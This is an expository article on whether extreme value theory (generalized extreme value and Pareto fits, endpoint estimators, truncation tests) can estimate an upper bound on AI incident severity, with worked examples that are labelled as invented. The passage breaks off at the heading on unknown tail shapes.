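# Can extreme value statistics put an upper bound on the worst AI incident?

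## What an upper bound on AI incident severity would mean

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values of a random quantity. Engineers use it to plan for floods, insurers use it to price rare large claims, and some of its methods estimate the largest value that could ever occur. Regulators, insurers and developers of AI systems could use such an estimate, because they have to plan for the worst that one AI incident could do. Regulators have to set the liability cover that a licence requires, insurers the limit on a policy, and developers the loss that a safety plan allows for.

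An analyst can get an upper bound by assuming one. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) describes how to express a firm's AI risk as a single sum of money. In its worked example, the analyst enters a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for each kind of loss ($14,000, for instance, as the most that fines and judgments can cost), and a simulation draws losses from those ranges. The simulated losses are therefore capped by the maximums the analyst entered. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter and allows a figure for extreme losses only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, it calls for severe but plausible scenarios with no probability attached.

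Extreme value theory offers a third route, which is to estimate the ceiling from recorded incidents. This can work only if a limit exists, data can reveal it, and it is low enough to be useful. For deaths a limit exists, since no incident can kill more people than are alive, but a ceiling of about eight billion is too high to help a regulator plan. For financial losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) indicates roughly how low a limit would have to be to help an insurer. It estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets without exceeding their capacity, and that private markets could hardly insure anything much larger. There are few ready-made answers to these questions. Extreme value theory and AI research both go back about a century, but *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de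 Carvalho and Richards, 2026) observes that researchers are only now beginning to connect them.

### Incidents, severity and tails

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or contributed to, actual harm. Its severity is the size of that harm on a stated scale, such as deaths, dollars lost or records exposed. The scale has to measure amounts, but incident databases often hold ratings, and a rating scale has a maximum only because its designers chose one. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the severity values in MIT's incident data as ordinal, which means that a higher rating is worse by an unstated margin.

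Anyone estimating an upper bound also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, describes 425 large insurance claims that a multinational oil company made over 15 years. Some of the claims arose from the same event, and grouping them left 393. The choice matters more with AI, because many products run on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Three providers of these models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model can hit thousands of policyholders at once. Such an event could be the largest on record if it were counted as one incident, but it would hardly show among the extremes if it were counted as thousands of small ones.

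A distribution describes how probability spreads over the possible severities. For any value x, the distribution function F(x) is the probability that an incident's severity is x or less, and the survival function 1 − F(x) is the probability that it is greater. The tail is the part of the distribution that covers the rare, largest values. The upper endpoint is the smallest value that the quantity cannot exceed, or infinity if there is no such value. The upper endpoint of a die roll is six, although any larger number is also an upper bound.

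In a heavy tail, the probability of an event falls off as a power of its size, so doubling the size always cuts the probability by about the same factor. A few events can then make up most of the total. The oil company's largest claim was 26% of everything it claimed, and its ten largest were 55%, which Smith and Weissman call fairly typical of insurance data. Trout and colleagues expect AI losses to follow the same pattern because so many businesses depend on the same few models.

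### The largest so far, in a period, and possible

The phrase "worst case" can refer to several quantities, and a record of floods shows how they differ. The British meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson analysed the highest flood of each year at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934. Smith and Weissman reproduce the data and the results:

| Quantity | Level at Hartford |
|---|---|
| Largest flood in the 92 years | 30 feet |
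| 100-year level (a 1% chance of a higher flood in any one year) | 29.0 feet |
| 1,000-year level (a 0.1% chance in any one year) | 30.9 feet |
| Estimated upper endpoint, or "absolute maximum" | 33.2 feet |

The largest flood so far is an observed value, and it can only go up as the record gets longer, even if the river doesn't change. The 100-year and 1,000-year levels come from a fitted curve, and every distribution has such levels, whether or not it has a finite endpoint. The endpoint doesn't depend on the length of the record or on any planning period, and 33.2 feet is only an estimate of it.

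Writing about AI sometimes confuses the largest severity observed so far with the endpoint, the largest severity possible. Trout and colleagues warn that "the upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising", and cite the step from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They are describing the largest severity so far, which would rise as incidents accumulated even if the technology did not change. The rise alone is therefore not evidence that the endpoint has moved, or that a finite one exists.

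There is a reasonable case for estimating only the level to expect over a given period, without estimating the endpoint. On 30 June 2021 the Canadian city of Kelowna recorded 44.6°C, more than 5°C above the next highest yearly maximum in a series that begins in 1984. Smith and Weissman fitted a model to the readings up to 2020 and took account of how warm the wider region was in summer 2021. The model gave a probability of 0.56 that the endpoint was above 44.6°C, and therefore 0.44 that the temperature Kelowna had recorded was impossible. Smith and Weissman consider the chance of such an event more meaningful than how it compares with a theoretical limit, and they put that chance at about 0.0035 for 2021, or once in roughly 300 years.

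An insurer who writes one-year policies can use a 300-year level. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to rule an outcome out, because some years, by definition, exceed it.

### The limit law for maxima

Suppose that n incidents have severities X₁, …, Xₙ, that these are independent of one another, and that they all come from the same distribution F. Call the largest of them Mₙ. It stays at or below x only if every single incident does, so

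P(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

As n grows, this probability goes to zero for every x below the endpoint. In other words, the maximum creeps up towards the endpoint, finite or infinite, which is true but of little help. The theory becomes useful once the maximum is rescaled by subtracting a number bₙ and dividing by a positive number aₙ, both of which may change with n. R. A. Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett argued in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved in 1943, that if the rescaled maximum settles down to any limiting distribution at all (other than a single fixed value), then that distribution has the form

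H(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ) },

wherever the square bracket is positive. When ξ is zero the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − μ)/ψ] }. Statisticians call this family the generalized extreme value distribution. The number μ fixes its location and ψ its spread. The extreme value index ξ fixes the shape of the tail, and the question of a ceiling turns on it. If ξ is negative, the distribution stops at μ − ψ/ξ. Jenkinson's Hartford estimates were μ = 19.68, ψ = 3.48 and ξ = −0.258, which is where the 33.2 feet came from.

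The result resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values tend towards the bell curve under mild conditions on the values' distribution. Maxima have so few possible limiting shapes because of a property called max-stability, which the lecture slides *Extremes Overview* explain with weather records. The maximum of 100 consecutive years is also the largest of the ten decade maxima, so the limiting distribution for long periods must have the same shape as the one for short periods. Only this family meets that condition.

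### The law for exceedances

Taking one maximum per year throws away a good deal of data, since a bad year may hold several events worse than the worst event of a quiet year. The alternative is to fix a high threshold u and to study every exceedance, that is, every observation above it. A. A. Balkema and Laurens de Haan, in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), approached this as a question about survival: given that something has lasted to a great age, how much longer will it last? Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, turned the idea into a method for estimating the probability of very large future observations. For a high enough threshold, the amount by which an exceedance goes over it approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

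P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. The scale σ depends on the threshold. The index ξ is the same number as in the law for maxima.

When ξ is negative, the expression reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so the upper endpoint is u + σ/|ξ|. Estimators of the largest possible value build on this relation, and the endpoint can be very sensitive to ξ. In an invented example with a threshold of 100 deaths and a scale of 50, the worst possible incident kills 300 people if ξ = −0.25 and 1,100 if ξ = −0.05. If ξ = +0.05, there is no upper limit.

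### What the theorems assume

Both theorems, in their basic form, require independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model of catastrophic losses from frontier AI. In that model, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each event's loss is an independent draw from a single distribution, which an analyst must be able to specify.

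AI incidents are a poor fit for the assumption that losses are independent and identically distributed. Shared foundation models make losses depend on one another. The distribution is also likely to change over time. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so incidents from 2022 and 2026 involve very different systems. Statisticians can let the parameters vary with measured conditions, as Smith and Weissman did with regional temperature for Kelowna. But the endpoint then holds only for given conditions, and a bound estimated from today's systems may not apply to their successors.

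The theorems also require that a limiting distribution exists. This is the lesser worry because, as Pickands notes, the condition holds for all common continuous distributions. Smith and Weissman give an exception in an earlier draft of their book, the survival function 1/ln x for x above e (about 2.72). Under that distribution, the chance of exceeding a million is about 7%, and the chance of exceeding a trillion is 3.6%. The tail is so heavy that no rescaling of the maximum produces a limit.

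### The three domains

Distributions for which the theorems hold fall into three classes, or domains, according to the sign of ξ.

| Domain | ξ | A familiar member | Upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Negative | Uniform distribution on 0 to 1 | Always finite |
| Gumbel | Zero | Normal distribution (the bell curve) | Finite or infinite |
| Fréchet | Positive | Pareto distribution (a power law) | Always infinite |

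The uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, has ξ = −1. Its density stays constant up to the endpoint, so the largest of 1,000 draws typically lies within about a thousandth of 1. The normal distribution has no endpoint, but its tail shrinks faster than any negative power of x. The Pareto distribution has survival function x^(−α) and ξ = 1/α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

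In the table's Weibull case, a negative ξ implies a finite upper limit. In the Gumbel case, where ξ is zero, a limit may or may not exist, because Gnedenko's condition for the Gumbel domain allows both finite and infinite endpoints.

A short calculation proves the point. Let a quantity take values between 0 and 1 and have the survival function

1 − F(x) = exp(−x/(1 − x)).

At x = 0 this equals one, and it falls to zero as x approaches 1, so the upper endpoint is 1. A test due to Richard von Mises, which Smith and Weissman set out, identifies the domain. In this test, φ(x) is the survival function divided by the probability density, and ξ is the limit of φ's slope at the endpoint. Here the density is the survival function divided by (1 − x)², so φ(x) = (1 − x)². Its slope is −2(1 − x), which tends to zero at x = 1. So ξ = 0, and the distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain even though it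 has a finite upper endpoint.

Such a ceiling is very hard to detect in practice. The chance of exceeding 0.9 is about one in 8,100, and of exceeding 0.95 about one in 178 million. The largest of a million draws would typically be near 0.93, whereas the largest of a million draws from a uniform distribution with the same endpoint would typically be within about a millionth of 1.

This case arises in practice. A lognormal quantity, meaning one whose logarithm follows the bell curve, can never fall below zero, yet Smith and Weissman show that its minima follow the Gumbel law. The negative of a lognormal quantity therefore has a finite upper bound, and its maxima follow the Gumbel law. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, constructed an estimator for this situation, partly in response to a study of ultimate athletics records by John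 Einmahl and Jan Magnus. That study had left several events without an estimated limit because their estimates of ξ were near zero.

A fitted curve can also imply an upper bound where none exists. The maxima of normal samples approach the Gumbel law so slowly that, for any realistic sample size, a Weibull law with a slightly negative ξ describes them better. Smith and Weissman give the best value of ξ as roughly −1/bₙ², where bₙ is the level that one draw in n exceeds. For the largest of 1,000 draws, ξ is about −0.1. The fitted curve would then imply an upper bound a little over six standard deviations above the mean, although the normal distribution has no upper bound. A negative true ξ does guarantee a finite endpoint, but a negative estimate is much weaker evidence of one.

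### What taking logarithms changes

Losses that range from hundreds of dollars to billions are hard to plot or model directly, so analysts often work with their logarithms. Taking logarithms can move a distribution from one domain to another. If X follows a Pareto distribution with survival function x^(−α), its natural logarithm exceeds y exactly when X exceeds e^y, which has probability e^(−αy). The logarithm therefore follows an exponential distribution, with ξ = 0. Every Fréchet tail likewise becomes a Gumbel tail on the logarithmic scale, where the old index only measures spread.

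Taking logarithms of losses doesn't change whether they have a finite upper limit. A Weibull tail with a positive endpoint also keeps its index, because the logarithm is nearly linear close to that endpoint. So an analyst who finds ξ near zero for the logarithms of AI losses learns little about whether they have a ceiling, because both an unbounded power law in dollars and some bounded tails would give that result.

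When the estimated endpoint is finite on the logarithmic scale, converting it to dollars magnifies the error. On a base-10 scale, an estimate of 10, give or take 1, corresponds to a worst loss of $10 billion, with a range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Private insurers could absorb a $1 billion loss, but $100 billion is well beyond the capacity that Trout and colleagues ascribe to them.

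## How the largest possible value is estimated from the largest observed ones

The largest loss on record is an estimate of the upper endpoint. It gets closer to the endpoint as records accumulate, but it is nearly always too low, and that value alone doesn't show by how much. The methods below estimate the gap from the spacing of the other large values. They make different assumptions about the tail, and in a small sample those assumptions can account for most of the difference between their estimates.

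Suppose the six largest losses in a set of incidents, in thousands of dollars, were 1,000, 400, 200, 100, 60 and 40. Six values are far too few for a real estimate, because the theory behind these methods assumes a large sample, but they are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

The most direct method is to fit a GPD. The analyst picks a threshold u, subtracts it from every loss above it, and looks for the ξ and σ that best match the resulting excesses y₁, …, y_k. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which selects the parameters under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. In symbols, the analyst maximises

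L(ξ, σ) = ∏ (1/σ)(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1).

If the fitted ξ is negative, the estimated endpoint is u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero or positive, the fitted curve has no endpoint, so this method, unlike some others, can give "no upper bound" as a result.

An analyst who searches only among negative values of ξ loses this safeguard. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2017) restricted the search this way in a simulation study, which was reasonable because all the simulated data had a finite endpoint. With real losses, the same restriction would produce a finite upper bound whatever the data.

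Analysts choose the threshold by judgment, commonly setting it at the (k+1)th largest observation, which leaves k exceedances. If k is small, the estimate rests on a few values and varies widely from sample to sample, while a large k biases the estimate by including many ordinary losses that the GPD doesn't describe. Analysts therefore compute the estimate for many values of k, plot the results, and look for a stretch where the curve is roughly flat.

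In a small sample, there may be no range of k, the number of largest values used, that gives stable estimates. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário drew 300 samples of 1,000 observations from each of several bounded distributions. The GPD endpoint estimates were very unstable when k was below about 100, and when the true ξ was −0.2 they remained so until k reached about 300. The method did help at the best k. For one distribution with an endpoint of 1 and ξ = −0.2, its average error was 0.095, compared with 0.187 for the sample maximum. But finding the best k required knowing the true endpoint, which is unknown for real losses.

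### Where the usual standard errors fail

An estimated endpoint needs a margin of error, and the standard formulas for that margin hold only when ξ is above −1/2. This restriction comes from how the tail behaves near its endpoint, θ. For a wide class of bounded tails, the chance of exceeding x is approximately c(θ − x)^α when x is near θ, where c is a constant and α = 1/|ξ|. Observations near the endpoint are very sparse when α is large and become more concentrated there as α decreases.

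Standard errors for maximum likelihood come from the Fisher information, which measures how much information each observation carries about a parameter. For the endpoint, this depends on the average of 1/(θ − x)². Near the endpoint the density is proportional to (θ − x)^(α−1), so the average behaves like the integral of z^(α−3) from zero, where z = θ − x. The integral is finite only if α > 2, or equivalently ξ > −1/2. In *Maximum Penalized Likelihood Estimation for the Endpoint and Exponent of a Distribution*, Wang, Peng and colleagues call α > 2 the regular case and α ≤ 2 the irregular case. They credit Peter Hall (1982) for work on the regular case and Richard Smith (1985), among others, for work on the irregular one.

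The distance between the sample maximum and the endpoint typically shrinks in proportion to n^ξ, where n is the number of observations. If ξ is −0.2, halving the distance takes 32 times as many observations, so using the other large values as well can help a lot. Hall (1982), in *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution*, obtained a better estimator by using more of the top values as the sample grew, where earlier methods had used a fixed few. If ξ is −1, halving the distance takes only twice as many observations. When ξ is below −1/2, the maximum approaches the endpoint faster than 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary standard errors shrink. As a result, the errors of the likelihood estimate no longer follow a bell curve, and the usual interval of two standard errors either side is not justified.

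Maximum likelihood fails if the search includes values of ξ below −1, because the likelihood then grows without limit as the proposed endpoint falls towards the largest observation. The estimated ceiling is then exactly the largest loss so far. Analysts avoid this by excluding values of ξ below −1 and looking for a local peak in the likelihood, but a particular sample may not have one.

The six invented losses are such a sample. With the threshold at 100, the excesses are 900, 300 and 100. The likelihood rises steadily as the proposed endpoint falls from infinity toward 1,000, so the only estimate the method can give is the largest observed loss.

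Several methods can estimate the endpoint when maximum likelihood cannot. Wang and colleagues multiply the likelihood by a factor that falls to zero as the proposed endpoint approaches the largest observation, which guarantees an estimate above it whenever the two largest observations differ. *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods* (Hall and Wang, 1999) proposes an estimator that exists much more often than the maximum likelihood estimator when only a few extremes are available.

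Ceilings in the irregular case are the easiest to locate, although the mathematics is awkward. For the uniform distribution, where ξ is −1, an old rule estimates the endpoint by adding the gap between the two largest observations to the largest one. With 100 observations, the rule's typical error is about 1.4% of the endpoint, according to error formulas from Wang and colleagues, and their own estimator reduces it to about 1%. For the six losses, the old rule gives 1,000 + 600 = 1,600. There is little reason to trust this estimate, because losses that fall from 1,000 to 400 to 200 look nothing like a uniform sample near its upper end.

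### The moment estimator

An analyst can also estimate ξ from averages, without maximising anything. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*, start from the k largest observations and divide each by the (k+1)th largest. They then take the natural logarithms of these ratios. Call the average of the logarithms M₁ and the average of their squares M₂. The estimate is

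ξ̂ = M₁ + 1 − ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂).

M₁ alone is B. M. Hill's older estimator, which works only for heavy tails. The remaining terms extend it to any value of ξ. In large samples, if the true ξ is positive, M₁ tends to ξ and the remaining terms cancel out. If ξ is negative, M₁ tends to zero and the remaining terms tend to ξ. The full estimator has a standard error of about 1/√k when ξ is near zero. If the estimate is negative, the endpoint can be calculated from the threshold and an estimate of the scale, as with the GPD.

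For the six losses with k = 3, the ratios are 10, 4 and 2. That makes M₁ = 1.461 and M₂ = 2.568, so ξ̂ is about −0.495 and the estimated endpoint is 973. The true endpoint cannot be 973, because a loss of 1,000 has already happened. In *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015) note that the moment estimator can produce values below the sample maximum, and they use the maximum instead when this happens.

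Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário include in their simulations a variant that uses the raw excesses instead of the logarithms. With the same three losses and the same threshold, its estimate of the endpoint is 1,920. The two versions should agree in very large samples from a bounded tail, but here one estimate is nearly double the other.

### A finite endpoint in the Gumbel domain

The methods so far give a finite endpoint only when the estimate of ξ is negative. The previous section showed that a tail with ξ = 0 can also have a finite endpoint, but σ/|ξ| cannot be used to estimate it. Fraga Alves and Neves therefore built an estimator that does not use ξ.

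The idea is easiest to see in terms of levels. Let U(t) be the level that one observation in t exceeds. As t increases, U(t) climbs towards the endpoint, and the distance left to climb is the sum of the steps from U(t) to U(2t), from U(2t) to U(4t), and so on. If the endpoint is finite, the steps add up to a finite total. Fraga Alves and Neves estimate this total from the sample, in effect averaging over different starting points. A sample has no observations beyond its maximum, so the sum has to stop there. Write X(1) for the largest observation, X(2) for the second largest, and so on. After some algebra the estimator becomes

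x̂ = X(1) + Σ aᵢ [X(k+1) − X(k+1+i)], with i running from 0 to k − 1,

where the weights are aᵢ = log₂((k+i+1)/(k+i)) and add up to one. The estimate is the sample maximum plus a weighted average of gaps between lower observations.

For the six losses with k = 3, the fourth-largest value is 100, and the calculation is as follows:

| i | Weight | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log₂(4/3) = 0.415 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 |
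| 1 | log₂(5/4) = 0.322 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 12.9 |
| 2 | log₂(6/5) = 0.263 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 15.8 |

The gaps contribute 28.7, so the estimated endpoint is about 1,029, only 3% above the record. The estimate doesn't use the losses of 400 and 200, so it would be the same if they had been 900 and 800.

The estimate is never below the sample maximum, which Fraga Alves and Neves present as a major advantage over the older methods. They also prove that it converges to the true endpoint as the sample grows, provided that k grows too, but more slowly than the sample. The proof assumes that the endpoint is finite. If it is infinite, the formula still produces a finite number from any finite set of data, so a finite estimate is not evidence that a ceiling exists.

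For quantities that cannot be negative, such as losses or deaths, the estimate can't exceed the record by more than the (k+1)th largest value, X(k+1), because the weights add up to one and no gap can be larger than X(k+1). In 1,000 draws from a power law with ξ = 1, which has no upper limit, the largest value will typically be around 1,000 and the 51st largest about 20. With k = 50, the formula therefore puts the "ceiling" no more than about 2% above the record, even though another 9,000 draws would typically raise the record about tenfold.

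### Extending the estimator to every bounded tail

Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário later showed that the same formula converges to the endpoint of any bounded tail with ξ at or below zero, so an analyst can use it without first deciding which domain the data belong to. In one set of their simulations, with ξ = −0.2 and the best k for each method, its average error was 0.041, compared with 0.128 for the GPD and 0.231 for the sample maximum. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the general estimator was less accurate than the GPD, with an average error of 0.129 compared with 0.095.

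Its main strength is that it varies less than the other methods when k is small. Some of this stability comes from staying close to the sample maximum, which is a drawback if the largest possible value is far above anything observed.

An analyst who also wants a margin of error has to estimate the index, ξ. An upper confidence bound is a figure computed from the data that should lie above the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. The formula that Fraga Alves and colleagues give for this bound requires estimates of both ξ and the scale of the tail. The point estimate avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating ξ, but a regulator would need the upper bound.

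They also used the estimator to test which domain of attraction the data come from. The test statistic is the distance from the (k+1)th largest value to the estimated endpoint, divided by the distance from the (k+1)th to the (2k+1)th largest value. An unusually large ratio points to a heavy tail with no limit, and an unusually small one to a bounded tail with negative ξ. A ratio in between is compatible with the Gumbel domain, which leaves open whether the tail has a limit. In the simulations, the test was worse at detecting bounded tails than heavy ones.

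The six losses allow this test only with k = 2, which is much too small for a reliable result. The estimated endpoint is 1,042, but the test gives some evidence of a heavy tail, which would have no endpoint. The p-value is about 0.04, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the starting assumption, here the Gumbel domain, is true.

### Tails that are cut off

A GPD with negative ξ thins out in a regular way all the way to its endpoint. Other quantities may follow a heavy tail for most of their range and then stop. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes give the example of the maximum possible loss in an insurance treaty. Statisticians model this as truncation, the absence from a distribution of all values beyond some limit T. They start from a parent distribution, which may have no upper limit, and keep only the values below T. If the parent is a power law with exponent α, the chance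 that an exceedance of the threshold u is greater than x becomes

[(x/u)^(−α) − (T/u)^(−α)] / [1 − (T/u)^(−α)], for x between u and T.

The truncated distribution has ξ = −1. Very close to T, the parent's density is nearly constant, so the tail there looks like the end of a uniform distribution. But observations that close to T can be very rare. For example, if a power law with α = 1 starts at 1 and stops at 1,000, its tail looks uniform only above roughly 900, and only about one observation in 9,000 falls there. With a threshold of 10, nearly all the exceedances look like draws from an unlimited power law. An ordinary GPD fit can therefore give a positive ξ at one threshold and a negative one at another, even though the limit is the same.

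The truncated-tail methods estimate the parent's index and the cut-off separately. For a power-law parent, Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes first estimate α, provisionally treating the largest observation M as the cut-off. They then estimate T as

T̂ = u × [(1 − 1/(k+1)) / ((u/M)^α − 1/(k+1))]^(1/α).

The term (u/M)^α is the share of exceedances expected above the record under the parent distribution. With k exceedances and no truncation, this share should be near 1/(k+1). If it is clearly larger, the parent distribution predicts large values that are missing from the data, and the formula gives a finite T. If it is 1/(k+1) or less, no large values are missing, and there is no finite estimate. The ordinary GPD fit can also fail to give a finite estimate, while the Fraga Alves and Neves estimator always gives one.

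Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2016), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, extended the approach to parent distributions with any ξ above −1/2, including those with thin tails. Their test statistic for truncation is the number of observations expected above the record under the fitted parent distribution. If that number is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. A test at the 5% level therefore detects truncation only when about three or more expected observations are missing.

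*Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) adds upper confidence bounds in a study of the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. The next table applies these formulas to an invented sample of 99 losses above a threshold of 10, with α fixed at 1 and only the largest loss changing from row to row.

| Largest loss | Expected number above it | p-value for no visible truncation | Estimated limit | 95% upper confidence bound |
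|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 424 | 970 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 990 | 7,000 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 3,960 | 10.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1.0 or fewer | 0.37 or more | None | None |

When the largest loss is 300, the data contain some information about a limit. When it is 800, the formula still gives an estimate of 3,960, but the upper bound is so high that it excludes almost nothing. A single new loss could move the result from the first row of the table to the last. The table also makes the method look better than it is, because in practice the analyst has to estimate α from the same 99 losses.

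### Truncation in real data

Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes applied their method to the 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people. On a logarithmic plot, the death tolls follow a straight line, as a power law should, and then bend downwards at the top. A fit to the 21 deadliest earthquakes gave α = 0.90 without truncation and 0.43 with it. The ordinary power law accounts for the bend with a thinner tail throughout, whereas the truncated one has a much heavier tail with an upper limit. Using the full set, they estimated that limit at around 400,000 deaths. They consider the fit convincing, although one of their two tests was only borderline significant, and only when it used few of the largest values.

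Evidence for an upper limit on wildfire size differs from place to place. For 2,296 fires in Alberta, the truncated model fitted much better than the unlimited one. For 2,627 fires in Portugal that each burned more than 100 hectares, the tests could not reject an unlimited power law. A cut-off found in one record is therefore weak evidence of a cut-off in another, even when the hazard is the same.

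The older endpoint methods perform poorly on truncated data. In simulations by Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, the ordinary GPD and moment estimates of ξ were heavily biased as estimates of the parent distribution's index. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues left both methods out of their earthquake study because they performed worse on truncated data, and left out the general endpoint estimator because its results were very volatile. When the simulated data were not truncated, however, the truncated model's estimates of ξ had the largest mean squared error of the four methods compared.

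A cut-off in the data can also come from how people collected them. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens analysed the sizes of diamonds from a mine whose recovery process may miss stones of roughly 30 to 60 carats. The missing stones lie in the waste dumps, and the analysis was meant to judge whether the dumps were worth mining again. Their Belgian river data have a similar flaw, because gauge readings may be too low when the river floods. In such cases T is a limit on the measurements, and the quantity itself can go higher. A record of AI losses could show the same pattern if the costliest cases ended in confidential settlements. The estimated limit would then apply only to disclosed losses, and an insurer who treated it as a limit on all losses would set aside too little money.

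The opposite error is also possible, because a real limit may not show in the data. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens distinguish rough truncation, where the cut-off visibly bends the tail above the chosen threshold, from light truncation, where the cut-off is too far out to do so. They conclude that light truncation is practically impossible to tell from no truncation. The limit of about eight billion deaths per incident is an example of light truncation. If death tolls above ten followed a power law with α = 1, only one in 800 million of those incidents would reach the limit, so a sample of any realistic size would look as if no limit existed.

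## How many records it takes to tell a bounded tail from an unbounded one

If severities above the threshold follow a GPD exactly, a few dozen to a few thousand exceedances can show that the tail is bounded. Without any assumption about the shape of the tail, no number of records can show this.

### If the exceedances follow a GPD exactly

Suppose the k exceedances are independent and follow a GPD exactly, with ξ above −1/2 so that the usual standard errors apply. In a large sample, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ then has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k.

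A test for a bounded tail starts from the hypothesis that ξ is zero, which makes the standard error 1/√k. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects that hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96/√k away from zero. Suppose the analyst also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of rejecting zero when ξ is in fact negative. A quantity that follows the bell curve has an 80% chance of falling below its mean plus 0.84 standard errors, so the true ξ has to lie that far below the cut-off of −1.96/√k. This gives

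|ξ|√k = 1.96 + 0.84(1 + ξ), or k = [1.96 + 0.84(1 + ξ)]² / ξ².

| True ξ | Height of the ceiling above the threshold | Exceedances needed | Records needed if the threshold keeps the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.5σ | 40 | 400 |
| −0.2 | 5σ | 170 | 1,700 |
| −0.1 | 10σ | 740 | 7,400 |
| −0.05 | 20σ | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Doubling the height of the ceiling roughly quadruples the number of exceedances needed to detect it. A one-sided test, which looks only for negative values of ξ, cuts the 740 exceedances to about 580, but the number needed still roughly quadruples when the ceiling doubles.

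In *Is there a cap on longevity?*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) drew 10,000 samples of 513 lifetimes beyond the age of 110 from a GPD with ξ = −0.108, which puts the endpoint at 124.3 years. Roughly 0.3% of the estimates of ξ were positive. The formula predicts the same share, because zero is 2.7 standard errors above the true value. Although almost all the estimates were negative, the formula implies that only about 70% of such samples would give an estimate significantly below zero. If the true ξ were zero, about half the samples would still give a negative estimate.

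With real data, choosing the threshold is also difficult. Belzile and colleagues also tested records of very old people in England and Wales. With the threshold at 108 years, 510 people exceeded it, and the data were hard to reconcile with ξ = 0 (p = 0.006). With the threshold at 109, 225 people remained, and the evidence against ξ = 0 disappeared (p = 0.30). By the formula above, 225 exceedances give 80% power only when ξ is about −0.18 or lower, so the test may have lost the power to detect a limit. The GPD may also not yet apply at 108, in which case the earlier result was misleading. We can't tell from the p-values alone which explanation is right.

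### Why the upper confidence bound is often infinite

It is easier to detect that a tail has an upper bound than to estimate where the bound is. Suppose an analyst has 30 exceedances of a threshold u and estimates a scale of σ = 10 and a shape of ξ = −0.2. The estimated endpoint is u + 10/0.2, or u + 50. The standard error of ξ is 0.8/√30, or 0.146, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.09. Because that interval includes zero and positive values, the upper confidence bound on the worst incident is infinite, even though the estimated endpoint is finite.

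The next table keeps the same two estimates and changes only the number of exceedances. For simplicity it treats the scale as known.

| Exceedances | Upper end of the 95% interval for ξ | Upper bound on the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | Infinite |
| 100 | −0.04 | u + 230 |
| 400 | −0.12 | u + 82 |
| 1,000 | −0.15 | u + 66 |

The bound first becomes finite at 62 exceedances, where it is enormous. Nearly all the uncertainty lies above the estimated endpoint, so Belzile and colleagues expect symmetric intervals around it to be extremely poor.

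Any valid method must often give an infinite upper bound when ξ is near zero. If the true ξ is zero, the GPD has no endpoint, so a valid 95% upper bound must be infinite in at least 95% of samples. Thirty exceedances from a GPD with ξ = −0.01 look almost the same as thirty from one with ξ = 0, so a valid bound must be infinite nearly as often for ξ = −0.01, even though that GPD has an endpoint at u + 100σ.

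Knowing more about the tail's form may not help. Raschke's *Consideration of prior information in the inference* (2018) examines a model in which earthquake magnitudes follow an exponential tail that stops abruptly at an unknown maximum. In one example, the largest of 4,000 earthquakes above magnitude 2.5 has a magnitude of 6.5. The tail's rate of decline is known, and if there were no maximum, one earthquake in 10,000 would exceed 6.5. The likelihood is highest for a maximum of 6.5 and falls as the proposed maximum rises. It levels off at about two-thirds of its peak, which is the likelihood with no maximum, so a standard 95% upper bound on the maximum is infinite.

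An analyst can force a finite estimate of the maximum by starting from a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about the maximum before seeing the data. Raschke shows that the estimate depends heavily on how wide the prior is. Widening a prior usually moves the estimate towards what the data alone would give, but here the estimate goes to infinity as the prior widens.

### If the shape of the tail is unknown

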